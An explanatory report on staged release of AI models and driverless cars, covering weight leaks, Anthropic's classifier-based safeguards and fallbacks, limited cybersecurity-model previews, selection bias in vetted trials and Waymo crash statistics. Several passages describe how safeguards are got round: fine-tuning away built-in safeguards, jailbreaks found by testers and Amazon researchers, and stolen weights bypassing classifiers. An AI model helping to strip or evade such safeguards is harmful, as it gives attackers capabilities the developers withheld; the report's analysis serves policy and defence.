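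These rates are assumed, but the pattern fits GPT‑2. Solaiman and colleagues expected their staged release to affect mainly people with low or middling skill and resources. Those people had shown little sign of being able to misuse the model, so the delay probably prevented little harm in 2019. A delay could prevent more harm with a model that lets unskilled people do serious damage.

Releasing smaller versions of a model first also gives no direct evidence about abilities that only the larger version has. When researchers gave GPT‑2 a sentence in Bangla, the largest version replied in Bangla script more often than the 774-million-parameter version did, though its replies were mostly gibberish.

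### Why a stage has to be reversible

OpenAI could not have withdrawn any size of GPT‑2 after publishing it. Releasing the model in stages still offered some protection, because OpenAI kept the larger versions on its own computers and could have cancelled the August release over problems found in May.

Stability AI lost that option with Stable Diffusion, an image generator it released in 2022. The company offered a hosted version before publishing the weights, but Solaiman reports that someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, more than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day, and the company was also giving the weights to researchers it approved. It could have shut down the hosted service at any time, but it couldn't retrieve weights from other people's computers.

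Stability AI officially released the weights on 22 August 2022 (Willison, 2022, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*), so the leak only brought forward a release the company had planned. But if the first-stage testers had found a serious problem after the leak, the company could no longer have withheld the model. Meta's LLaMA, a language model meant for researchers and governments, also leaked and ended up on the message board 4chan (Al-Sibai, *Loose Lips*).

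A leak of access is easier to contain. In April 2026 outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, apparently through one of the company's vendors. They were still using it when Fortune (2026) reported the breach. Anthropic had to find the intruders before it could remove them, but the model was still on servers where the company could cut off their access.

Anyone with the weights can also change the model. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for making images of identifiable people, which had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Stable Diffusion and Flux, a later open model, were common starting points. Of 2,000 variants that the researchers examined closely, 96% targeted women. Making a variant can take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes. Most of this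 probably follows from the official releases rather than the leak, but it shows that a developer can't stop such changes once the weights are out.

### What this means for open-weight models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do with a model on its own servers: monitor use, limit how fast people use it, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. The developer loses all of these powers over a downloaded copy. It can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it. A post-deployment performance threshold is therefore hard to enforce, since the developer cannot measure most of the model's use or withdraw it if it performs badly.

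Safeguards built into a model's weights are not enough to keep abilities withheld. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), users can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning. People have already done this to thousands of open-weight text models.

The useful stages for an open-weight model all come before publication. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) includes gated and researcher-only access among the intermediate options. Gated access that involves handing over the weights risks a leak, as Stability AI's and Meta's releases did. Hosted access is safer but reveals less about what people will do once they can fine-tune the model. Because publication can't be reversed, the decision to publish needs stronger evidence than a decision the developer can undo. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends setting concrete,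 testable safety criteria for that decision and not releasing a model that cannot meet them.

Delaying the release of a model's weights also delays the benefits. Open weights let people run a model privately, adapt it to neglected languages and audit it without the developer's permission. Withholding one model also doesn't keep an ability scarce for long. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, and suggests judging a release by the risk it adds to what is already available.

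### One model with two levels of safeguards

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. It made Claude Fable 5 generally available with strict safeguards, and gave a small group of vetted organisations Claude Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic could remove safeguards by subject. The first Mythos 5 users got the model without its cybersecurity safeguards, while a planned programme for biologists would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards and keep the cybersecurity ones.

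Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. They flag content about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to train a competing model on Fable 5's answers. When a classifier flags something, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

No classifier separates harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly. Anthropic therefore set Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless, which *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". A request to build a chain of software exploits is clearly harmful, while a request to find security flaws could be for attack or defence. The margin covers requests that are more likely to be harmless than either of these, and can include routine debugging. It catches dangerous requests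 that look innocent and makes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a safeguard, less effective, because someone who gets only slightly past the classifier reaches something harmless.

A simple calculation shows why a sensible margin can be wide. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the cost of answering a harmful request and C the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when

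p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + H)

If answering a harmful request does 1,000 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one, the developer should block any request with more than about a one in 1,000 chance of being harmful, even though most requests near that threshold are harmless. Giving a fallback answer instead of refusing reduces the harm of blocking a harmless request, so it justifies an even lower threshold.

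Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but the rate varied widely between users. Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries at first, so a biologist might have hit the fallback constantly while a novelist never saw it. The figure also includes both correct and mistaken triggers. If one session in 10,000 were dangerous and the classifiers caught every dangerous session, a 5% trigger rate would mean interrupting 499 harmless sessions for each dangerous one.

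### Loosening the safeguards

The first change made the safeguards stricter. Anthropic suspended both models on 12 June after a US government order. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked harmless coding requests more often than before.

In August Anthropic cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the classifier's rules to carve out harmless uses, consulted experts, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful research and on dual-use research, which could serve good or bad ends. This check works like a stage gate, though the announcement gives no pass mark. Anthropic says that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed Fable 5's release by weeks or months.

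A developer can loosen safeguards by improving the classifier or by permitting more uses, and only the second changes the intended limits. Anthropic seems to have done both with Fable 5.1, its September update. Some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic gave the new model a wider safety margin because it was better at cybersecurity, yet expected fewer mistaken blocks than Fable 5 had at launch. Anthropic also began allowing all users to search source code for vulnerabilities.

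Commercial pressure also pushes developers to loosen restrictions. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

### Less capable, or only less accessible?

The small GPT‑2 was clearly less capable than the large one, since no prompt could make it write as well. Fable 5 is harder to classify because it has the same weights as Mythos 5.

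The argument for calling Fable 5 less capable is that people use the whole system, not just the model's weights. With its classifiers set to block, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive cybersecurity. For someone who cannot get past the classifiers, this is no different from using a model that never learned the skill. Anthropic therefore says that Fable 5 has none of Mythos 5's unique offensive abilities. The safeguards have also held up fairly well. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, which is one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

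However, the model still has the withheld ability, and the safeguards that block it can fail. The cybersecurity tests did not include attempts to evade the safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief testing period. Within days of the launch, the US government received a report from Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so that bypass did not give access to anything beyond what those models could do. But someone who stole the model's weights would not need a jailbreak, because the classifiers are separate systems.

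Some safeguards reduce the model's own performance. According to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic also limits Fable 5's effectiveness when people use it to develop competing models, through methods such as altering the prompt or steering the model's internal state. Anthropic doesn't switch these users to another model or notify them. The running system is worse at the task in those sessions, but Anthropic can restore the ability at any time.

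Developers can withhold an ability more thoroughly by keeping the model from learning it in the first place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain intact and that a little more training can revive. The researchers instead filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data. A jailbreak can't uncover knowledge the model never learned, though someone with the weights and the missing material could still try to train the model on it.

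It is safer for a developer to plan as though a withheld ability is only "less accessible". That means judging capability thresholds with the safeguards off, and protecting Fable 5's weights as carefully as Mythos 5's. It also matters how much effort it takes to reach the withheld ability. For GPT‑2 it took about $50,000 and some skill, and each new group starting from scratch would have had to spend that again. A jailbreak may take longer to find, but once somebody publishes it, others can use it for free. A developer that hosts its model can respond to a jailbreak, as Anthropic did when it trained a classifier to block the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but developers can't add such a fix to other people's copies of weights they have published.

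## Choosing who uses the system first

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each gave a major new model to a small group of chosen organisations before the public could use it. All three models were good at finding security flaws in software, an ability that helps attackers as much as defenders. Who should go first depends on what the early stage is for.

### Learning, containment and a head start

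A developer that wants to find faults needs testers who use the system heavily, notice when it goes wrong and explain the problem clearly. The testers should also resemble the eventual customers, including the careless ones, because experts avoid some of the mistakes that reveal faults.

If the aim is containment, the first users should be people who are unlikely to misuse the system or let anyone else get hold of it. Tesla followed this reasoning when it offered early versions of its driving software to owners with high safe-driving scores. For a model that can break into computers, the best candidates are organisations that vet their staff, control their devices and keep records of who used the model.

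Early access gives defenders time to repair weaknesses before attackers get a similar tool. The best candidates maintain software that millions of people rely on, or run hospitals, banks and power grids, even if they don't write good reports about the model.

These aims often require different early users. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program from a home laptop is an excellent choice for a head start but a poor one for containment. A bank's security department is a safe choice, but its use of the model is a poor guide to how a student or a fraudster would use it.

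The aims also call for groups of different sizes. With a larger group, a head start protects more people, but containment is weaker. Suppose each organisation with access has a 0.5% chance of letting an outsider in during the limited stage, independently of the others. With 20 organisations, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 10%. It rises to 22% with 50 organisations, 63% with 200 and 96% with 650. The breach of Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed that this risk is real.

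Developers also have to decide whether to keep the system's safeguards on for early users. Defenders want them off, but a developer has to leave them on to learn how they affect honest users.

### Three limited releases

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The launch partners were eleven large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

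Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing on 2 June, many of them in industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic therefore chose new members mainly to give them a head start on attackers, but also required them to meet its security requirements to keep the system contained.

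OpenAI began a limited preview of its GPT‑5.6 models on 26 June, at the US government's request. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the first users as "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had approved these users, that there were roughly 20, and that OpenAI had not named them. The accounts differ on how much say the government had, since a company can share a list without seeking approval.

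On 30 September, Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to its own staff and to members of its Fairwind Program, which it had launched four weeks earlier with a smaller model. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) lists the groups that Google put first: governments and national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, and makers of widely used technology platforms. Fairwind had more than 650 partners at launch, though Google may not have given all of them Argon on the first day.

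| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT‑5.6 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First outside users | Just over 50 organisations, then about 150 more | Roughly 20 unnamed customers | Members of the Fairwind Program |
| Who chose them | Anthropic | OpenAI, with some government involvement | Google |
| Limited stage | 7 April to 9 June (63 days) | 26 June to 9 July (13 days) | 30 September to 13 October (13 days) |
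| Main stated purpose | Head start | Government request, and testing of safeguards | Head start, and adjustment of safeguards |
| What the public got | A later model, Fable 5, with strict safeguards | The GPT‑5.6 models | Argon |

Thirteen days is a short head start for defenders. If they knew about a set of flaws on the first day and fixed half of the remaining ones every 30 days, they would have fixed about 26% after 13 days and 77% after 63 days. In practice they would do worse, because they have to find the flaws first.

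The head start lasts until attackers can use a comparable model without effective safeguards, so good safeguards on the public version can extend it beyond public release. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards. Earlier comparable models also make a later developer's head start less valuable. When Google released Argon, some defenders had already been using Mythos Preview for nearly six months.

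### What the developers learned

Anthropic promised at the launch of Glasswing to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. After eight weeks, it said that partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching them. It planned to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. Finding more flaws protects nobody until they are patched, and a list of unpatched flaws is dangerous if it leaks. A joint report by three cybersecurity organisations, cited by CyberScoop, concluded that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term because attackers with AI could exploit flaws faster than anyone could patch them.

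Defenders with early access to Mythos could teach Anthropic about cybersecurity, but they were less able to show whether it could safely offer such a model to everyone. To find that out, Anthropic planned to put new safeguards on a less dangerous Claude Opus model and refine them there before relying on them for a model like Mythos. In effect, it ran two trials, one of Mythos with a few trusted users and one of the safeguards with the public on a weaker model.

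On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release. It released Fable 5 a week later. Anthropic had said that safeguards needed to be both strong and precise, and Fable 5's safety margin traded precision for strength. The release is easier to reconcile with the earlier statement if precision was what the safeguards still lacked on 2 June.

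OpenAI left its safeguards on during the GPT‑5.6 preview, partly to find out how they affected honest users. When its classifiers detect a possible violation in a higher-risk case, the system can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. This can delay or block legitimate work. OpenAI wanted to know whether partners could still finish their normal tasks "reliably and efficiently", and it planned to use their feedback to reduce unnecessary blocks before the wider release. It published the announcement on the first day of the preview, so the announcement includes no results.

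Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, reports that Google also said it was adjusting Argon's safeguards with feedback from early testers. But Fairwind members received a version without the cybersecurity safeguards, so while their everyday work could show what an unrestricted Argon can do, it could not show how often the public version would obstruct legitimate users. Google had other evidence. Riley (2026), in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, reports that internal and external red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, had tested the safeguards and that thousands of Google employees were using Argon.

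Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers the Fairwind Program and tests of how well the safeguards resist attack.

When Anthropic and OpenAI announced their limited releases, neither set a measurable condition for moving to the next stage. Anthropic said better safeguards had to come first but did not say how good they had to be. OpenAI gave a schedule instead, saying it planned to make GPT‑5.6 generally available "in the coming weeks". Outsiders could not tell from either announcement what result would delay the next stage.

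### Why a clean trial can mislead

Selection bias arises when the people in a trial differ from the people it is meant to represent in a way that affects the result. Vetting testers for trustworthiness creates this bias deliberately.

Suppose 1% of the public would try once to misuse a new model, and its safeguards fail against half of such attempts. If the developer opened the model to 1,000 people chosen at random, about ten would try and about five would succeed. The chance that nobody succeeded would be 0.995^1,000, or about 0.7%. A trial with no successful misuse would therefore be strong evidence that the safeguards fail less than half the time.

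Suppose the developer gives the model to 1,000 vetted testers, none of whom would attempt misuse. The trial will show no misuse whether the safeguards are perfect, fail half the time, or don't exist. If they fail half the time and the developer then releases the model to a million members of the public, about 10,000 will attempt misuse and 5,000 will succeed.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of belief. Imagine that the developer starts out thinking it equally likely that the safeguards are perfect and that they fail half the time. After the clean random trial, the probability that they fail half the time should drop to

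(0.5 × 0.0067) / (0.5 × 0.0067 + 0.5 × 1)

which is about 0.7%. After the clean trial with vetted testers it should still be 50%, because both hypotheses predicted that result with certainty.

Vetting is imperfect, so a vetted group may include a few people who would misuse the model, and the developer can learn a little about misuse from the trial. But if vetting cuts the rate of attempted misuse from one person in 100 to one in 10,000, the developer would need 100,000 vetted testers to see as many attempts as it would among 1,000 members of the public.

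A developer can get around part of this problem by separately estimating a, the share of users who attempt misuse, and s, the share of attempts that succeed. The share of users who succeed in misusing the model is then a × s. Trusted customers reveal almost nothing about either quantity. Red teams can estimate s because their job is to attack. OpenAI used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT‑5.6's safeguards, and it also had outside experts attack them. But a red team may miss a technique that a large crowd would find, and it can't show how many customers will attempt misuse. Attempts to misuse models that are already public give some idea of a, though a more powerful model may attract more attackers.

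Vetted testers are much more useful for studying mistaken blocks. Suppose safeguards wrongly interrupt one in five sessions of legitimate security work and one in 200 of all other sessions, and that security work makes up 2% of public use. A thousand sessions by security professionals would produce about 200 mistaken blocks to study. A thousand ordinary sessions would produce about nine, four of them in security work. The developer must not mistake the specialists' 20% rate for the rate among the public as a whole, which would be about 0.9%.

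### Government-approved access

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring AI models' cybersecurity abilities. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", a designation made by the director of the National Security Agency. The government, rather than the developer, sets this capability threshold.

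The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for releasing such models. Developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" got it, and work with the government to choose those partners. The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licensing or approval system.

A draft from May would have allowed the government up to 90 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. But the order's 30 days cover only the government's early access. The order doesn't limit how long the trusted partners then have the model before the public does, so a developer that follows the framework could wait much longer than a month to release it publicly.

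The law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) warns that the government may ask trusted partners to disclose sensitive information and agree to ongoing collaboration in return for their status.

The order's stated purpose for selecting partners is to "promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". This suggests a head start for defenders, but it provides no criteria for choosing between two electricity companies, or between a large bank and a small hospital.

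The government had not finished the framework when OpenAI began its preview on 26 June. OpenAI complied with the request but wrote that "this kind of government access process" should not become the long-term default. It argued mainly that such a process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cybersecurity defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI said it had agreed because it thought complying was the strongest path to a wider release within weeks.

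OpenAI objected to who controls the list and to the arrangement possibly becoming permanent, not to phased fielding itself. In the same announcement, it gave a separate reason for starting with a small group of users. GPT‑5.6 Sol, the most capable of the new models, had not crossed OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, but the company said tests could not capture every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools. OpenAI was already vetting security researchers and organisations for access to its more capable models, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

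The government has some advantages in choosing the first users, because it knows more than a developer about which utilities the country depends on and it doesn't sell AI subscriptions. But officials can favour political allies or exclude a company that has criticised them, and developers have commercial interests that could influence their choices. Either bias is hard to check for when neither the names of the chosen users nor the reasons for choosing them are public.

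Another weakness of leaving the choice entirely to developers is that it relies on their restraint. The advocacy group ARI called Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos responsible but voluntary, and argued that little would reliably compel the next developer to act similarly. Executive Order 14409 does not change this, because developers can decline to take part.

### Publishing the criteria

Google did not publish its selection criteria when it restricted an earlier security model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, to governments and trusted partners in July, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). Google has since disclosed, in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, that it checks an applicant's security history and record of ethical operations. Members may give access only to internal security teams, must track each employee's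 use and cannot share or resell the models. These rules make containment more credible, but they don't specify how good an applicant's record has to be.

Anthropic published much more detailed criteria when it expanded its Cyber Verification Program on 6 October. Approved users get Anthropic's most capable models, now including Claude Mythos 5.2, with fewer cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access.

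| Level | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

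Anthropic asks for more evidence at higher levels of access. An individual who wants Defense Access must prove their identity and describe their security work. A security firm seeking Red Team Access can offer a recognised testing accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either can apply if its business registration is at least a year old, it employs at least two certified testers, and it can show public information about its services and proof of recent work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

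Published criteria show rejected applicants what they lacked and let outsiders ask whether the company applies its rules consistently. The company still has discretion, however. Anthropic warns that meeting the description for Red Team Access does not guarantee approval, and it can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies. It also keeps users' data to watch for misuse, with some exemptions, and forbids certain activities at every level, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic.

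The criteria also favour early entrants. Anthropic is moving existing members of Project Glasswing to Specialized Access, the top level, while new applicants do not qualify for it just because they operate critical infrastructure. Some Glasswing members may do work that meets the new standard, but they will receive this access because they are already members.

The Cyber Verification Program is no longer phased fielding in the strict sense, because approved organisations keep abilities that the public does not have, and Anthropic has set no date or result after which everyone would get them. By contrast, Fable 5's first users could expect looser safeguards as the classifiers improved, and Argon's first users were two weeks ahead of everyone else. The entry requirements can also become stricter. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant logins and will no longer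 allow long-lived access keys.

### Who gets left out

Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company with a powerful model can find flaws that a rival would miss. Two large security companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, were in both Project Glasswing and Fairwind. Mythos Preview was also the strongest model on several tests of ordinary programming, which made it useful to businesses for more than defence.

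Choosing partners by how many people they protect tends to favour large organisations. A rural hospital may find it much harder to recover from an attack than a major cloud provider would, but only the provider can easily show that an attack on it would affect 100 million people. Countries are also unevenly represented. The organisations that Anthropic added in June were based in more than 15 countries, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had also received access. Many governments still had to rely on repairs made by others.

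One reply is that those repairs protect people outside the programme too. Anthropic reported flaws in OpenBSD, the Linux kernel and the video software FFmpeg to their maintainers, who patched the flaws for all users. A small company that runs Linux benefits without access to Mythos Preview. This is a good answer for widely shared software, but such repairs don't help a hospital whose weaknesses are in a program written only for it.

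Giving everyone access at once would also give it to attackers. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) accepted the restriction on the grounds that the software industry needed time to prepare. Equal access would remove the unfairness between defenders, but they would have to repair every flaw, since attackers would need to find only one left unrepaired.

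Developers can also limit the commercial advantage of early access through their terms. Fairwind members cannot resell access. Approval under Anthropic's programme covers only an organisation's own systems, and a firm needs separate permission to use the model in work for customers. Under these terms, a security company can still improve its own products before its rivals can.

Credits, donations and wider eligibility help smaller defenders. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing and related efforts, and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. In August it added a $35 million credit fund for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Executive Order 14409 directs the Department of Homeland Security to make AI security tools, including covered frontier models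 where appropriate, easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get.

These replies are fairly convincing for a 13-day head start, which is too short to affect many companies much, but weaker for a standing programme, where one developer's decisions could shape the security market for years. Delays matter there too. Anthropic says high demand is pushing reviews for Red Team Access past its two-week target, and a testing firm in that queue may be competing for contracts with one that already has access. At the launch of Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from industry and government might eventually be the best place for large cybersecurity projects like this one. Such a body could take over the choice of users from companies that also sell to them, though its own members might be among the applicants.

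## Staged deployment of driverless cars

Regulators have more control over the staging of driverless cars than of language models. A developer mostly decides for itself who gets a new chatbot and when, but in California, a company that wants to run cars without drivers needs a permit for each stage, and the permit limits where, when and how fast the cars may drive.

### Operational design domains

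An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a driving system's maker designed it to work. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* includes the environment, the time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic and road among these conditions. When Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, first charged for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, it could operate them only between 10 pm and 6 am, at up to 30 mph, and not in heavy rain or fog. These limits were part of its domain, and the company could widen them one at a time.

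California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to certify that it designed its cars to be unable to drive themselves outside their operational design domain, the conditions they are meant to handle. This is easy for limits that are on a map, such as a city boundary, but harder for conditions the car has to detect as it drives, such as a lane that a road crew closed an hour ago.

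### California's permits

California has allowed driverless testing and public use since 2 April 2018, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2018). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules in April 2026, which it summarises in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). An ordinary car needs three successive permits.

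| Permit | Person in the driver's seat | Driving required first | Fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Yes, ready to take over | None on public roads | No |
| Driverless testing | No | 50,000 miles with a test driver | No |
| Deployment | No | 50,000 miles without a driver | Yes, with a further permit from the state's Public Utilities Commission |

Heavy trucks, which the old rules excluded, must complete 500,000 miles at each phase. The company must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. Before deployment, it must provide records of its collisions, hard braking and stranded vehicles.

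The mileage requirement is a weak test of safety. Human drivers have about four injury crashes per million miles in the cities where Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, operates. An equally safe system would complete the required 50,000 miles without an injury crash 82% of the time (e^(−0.2)), and a system three times as dangerous would do so 55% of the time. The miles show that a company has some experience of the roads it wants to use, but the DMV has to judge safety mainly from the other evidence.

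In California, a company with a deployment permit must apply again before it moves to a new type of road or a new area, raises its cars' top speed by more than 15 mph, changes its operating hours, or removes a restriction such as a ban on driving in fog. Each new stage requires an updated safety case and 25,000 more test miles across the intended domain, fewer than the first stage requires.

The DMV can also shrink a domain by closing certain roads to a fleet or shortening its hours, and it can cut the fleet's size or require test drivers in the cars again. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington (2026). The listed grounds for refusing or suspending a permit do not include a crash rate. The DMV acts when it finds an "unreasonable risk" or an "imminent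 hazard", so California's stage gates require a fixed amount of driving but do not set a result that the driving must achieve.

### Employees, invited riders, then everyone

Within those permits, Waymo adds its own stages. In August 2021, it invited selected members of the public in San Francisco to ride with a safety driver. It began driverless rides there for its employees in March 2022, extended them to invited riders later that year, and opened the service to everyone in June 2024. It has used similar sequences in other cities.

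Waymo also treated freeways as a new stage. Its employees began taking driverless freeway rides in Phoenix in January 2024, and public rides followed in November 2025 in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. A year later Waymo was using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

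Selection bias is a smaller problem in trials of driverless cars than in trials of chatbots, because a passenger's character has little effect on how a car handles a junction. But passengers still choose the trips, so if employees mostly commute to an office, they will take few school runs or rides home from bars at 2 am. A company can correct for this by sending empty cars on more of these trips, although chatbot trials have no good equivalent.

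### Waymo's crash record

Waymo (2026) compares its cars with human drivers over more than 220 million driverless miles in five operating areas through March 2026, counting crashes regardless of fault. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) reports the differences as 45 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, 306 fewer with an airbag deployment, and 707 fewer with any reported injury.

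If 707 fewer crashes is an 82% reduction, human drivers would have had about 862 crashes and Waymo had about 155.

| Crashes over 220 million miles | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Rate per million miles, human and Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 48 | 3 | 0.22 and 0.01 | 94% (82–99%) |
| Airbag deployed | 373 | 67 | 1.70 and 0.30 | 82% (77–86%) |
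| Any reported injury | 862 | 155 | 3.92 and 0.70 | 82% (79–85%) |

The intervals assume that Waymo's counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare and independent events, and that the human rates are exact. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because the human rates are also estimates. The interval for serious crashes is wide because it rests on three events, but even its lower end is a large improvement. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in September Waymo put the reduction in serious crashes at 95%.

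An earlier peer-reviewed analysis in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo reports that the analysis found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. Waymo's researchers produced both comparisons, but the company must report crashes to federal authorities, which makes the underlying counts hard to manipulate.

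A bigger limitation is that the record provides no comparison for freeways. Waymo (2023) argued that a fair comparison has to account for road type, traffic, weather and hours of operation. Waymo's safety hub uses human crash rates for surface streets, which are ordinary roads rather than freeways. The record is still strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on the city streets they use.

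### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

American drivers have roughly 1.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a company would need 250 million miles (3 / 0.000000012) without a fatal crash to be 95% confident that its cars' rate was lower. Each fatal crash would raise the required mileage.

| What the company wants to show | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| A rate below the human average, after no fatal crashes | 250 million |
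| The same, after one | 395 million |
| The same, after two | 525 million |
| The same, if its true rate is 20% below the human average (80% chance of success) | 12 billion |

In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and one person died. Waymo could hardly have prevented the crash, but a comparison that counts crashes regardless of fault has to include it.

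A large safety improvement is much easier to prove than a small one. At just over 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach 525 million miles in the second half of 2027. If its cars have 80% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, that distance would give it a good chance of proving they have fewer. A company whose cars had only 20% fewer would need nearly 60 years at the same pace.

These figures favor the companies. The national average includes rural roads, which are deadlier per mile than city streets, so a fair comparison for a city service would use a lower human death rate and require more miles. Waymo's total also combines miles driven by different software versions over several years. If regulators counted only the current version's miles, no company that updates its software every few weeks could accumulate enough to show how its death rate compares with that of human drivers.

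A reduction in serious injuries can be detected sooner than a reduction in deaths, because human drivers cause crashes with serious injuries about 18 times as often as fatal ones. Fewer serious injuries are good evidence of fewer deaths as long as the two usually have the same causes. That may not be true of a driverless car, which might avoid nearly all the ordinary mistakes that injure people and still have a rare fault that sends it into a road crew at 65 mph.

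### Moving onto freeways

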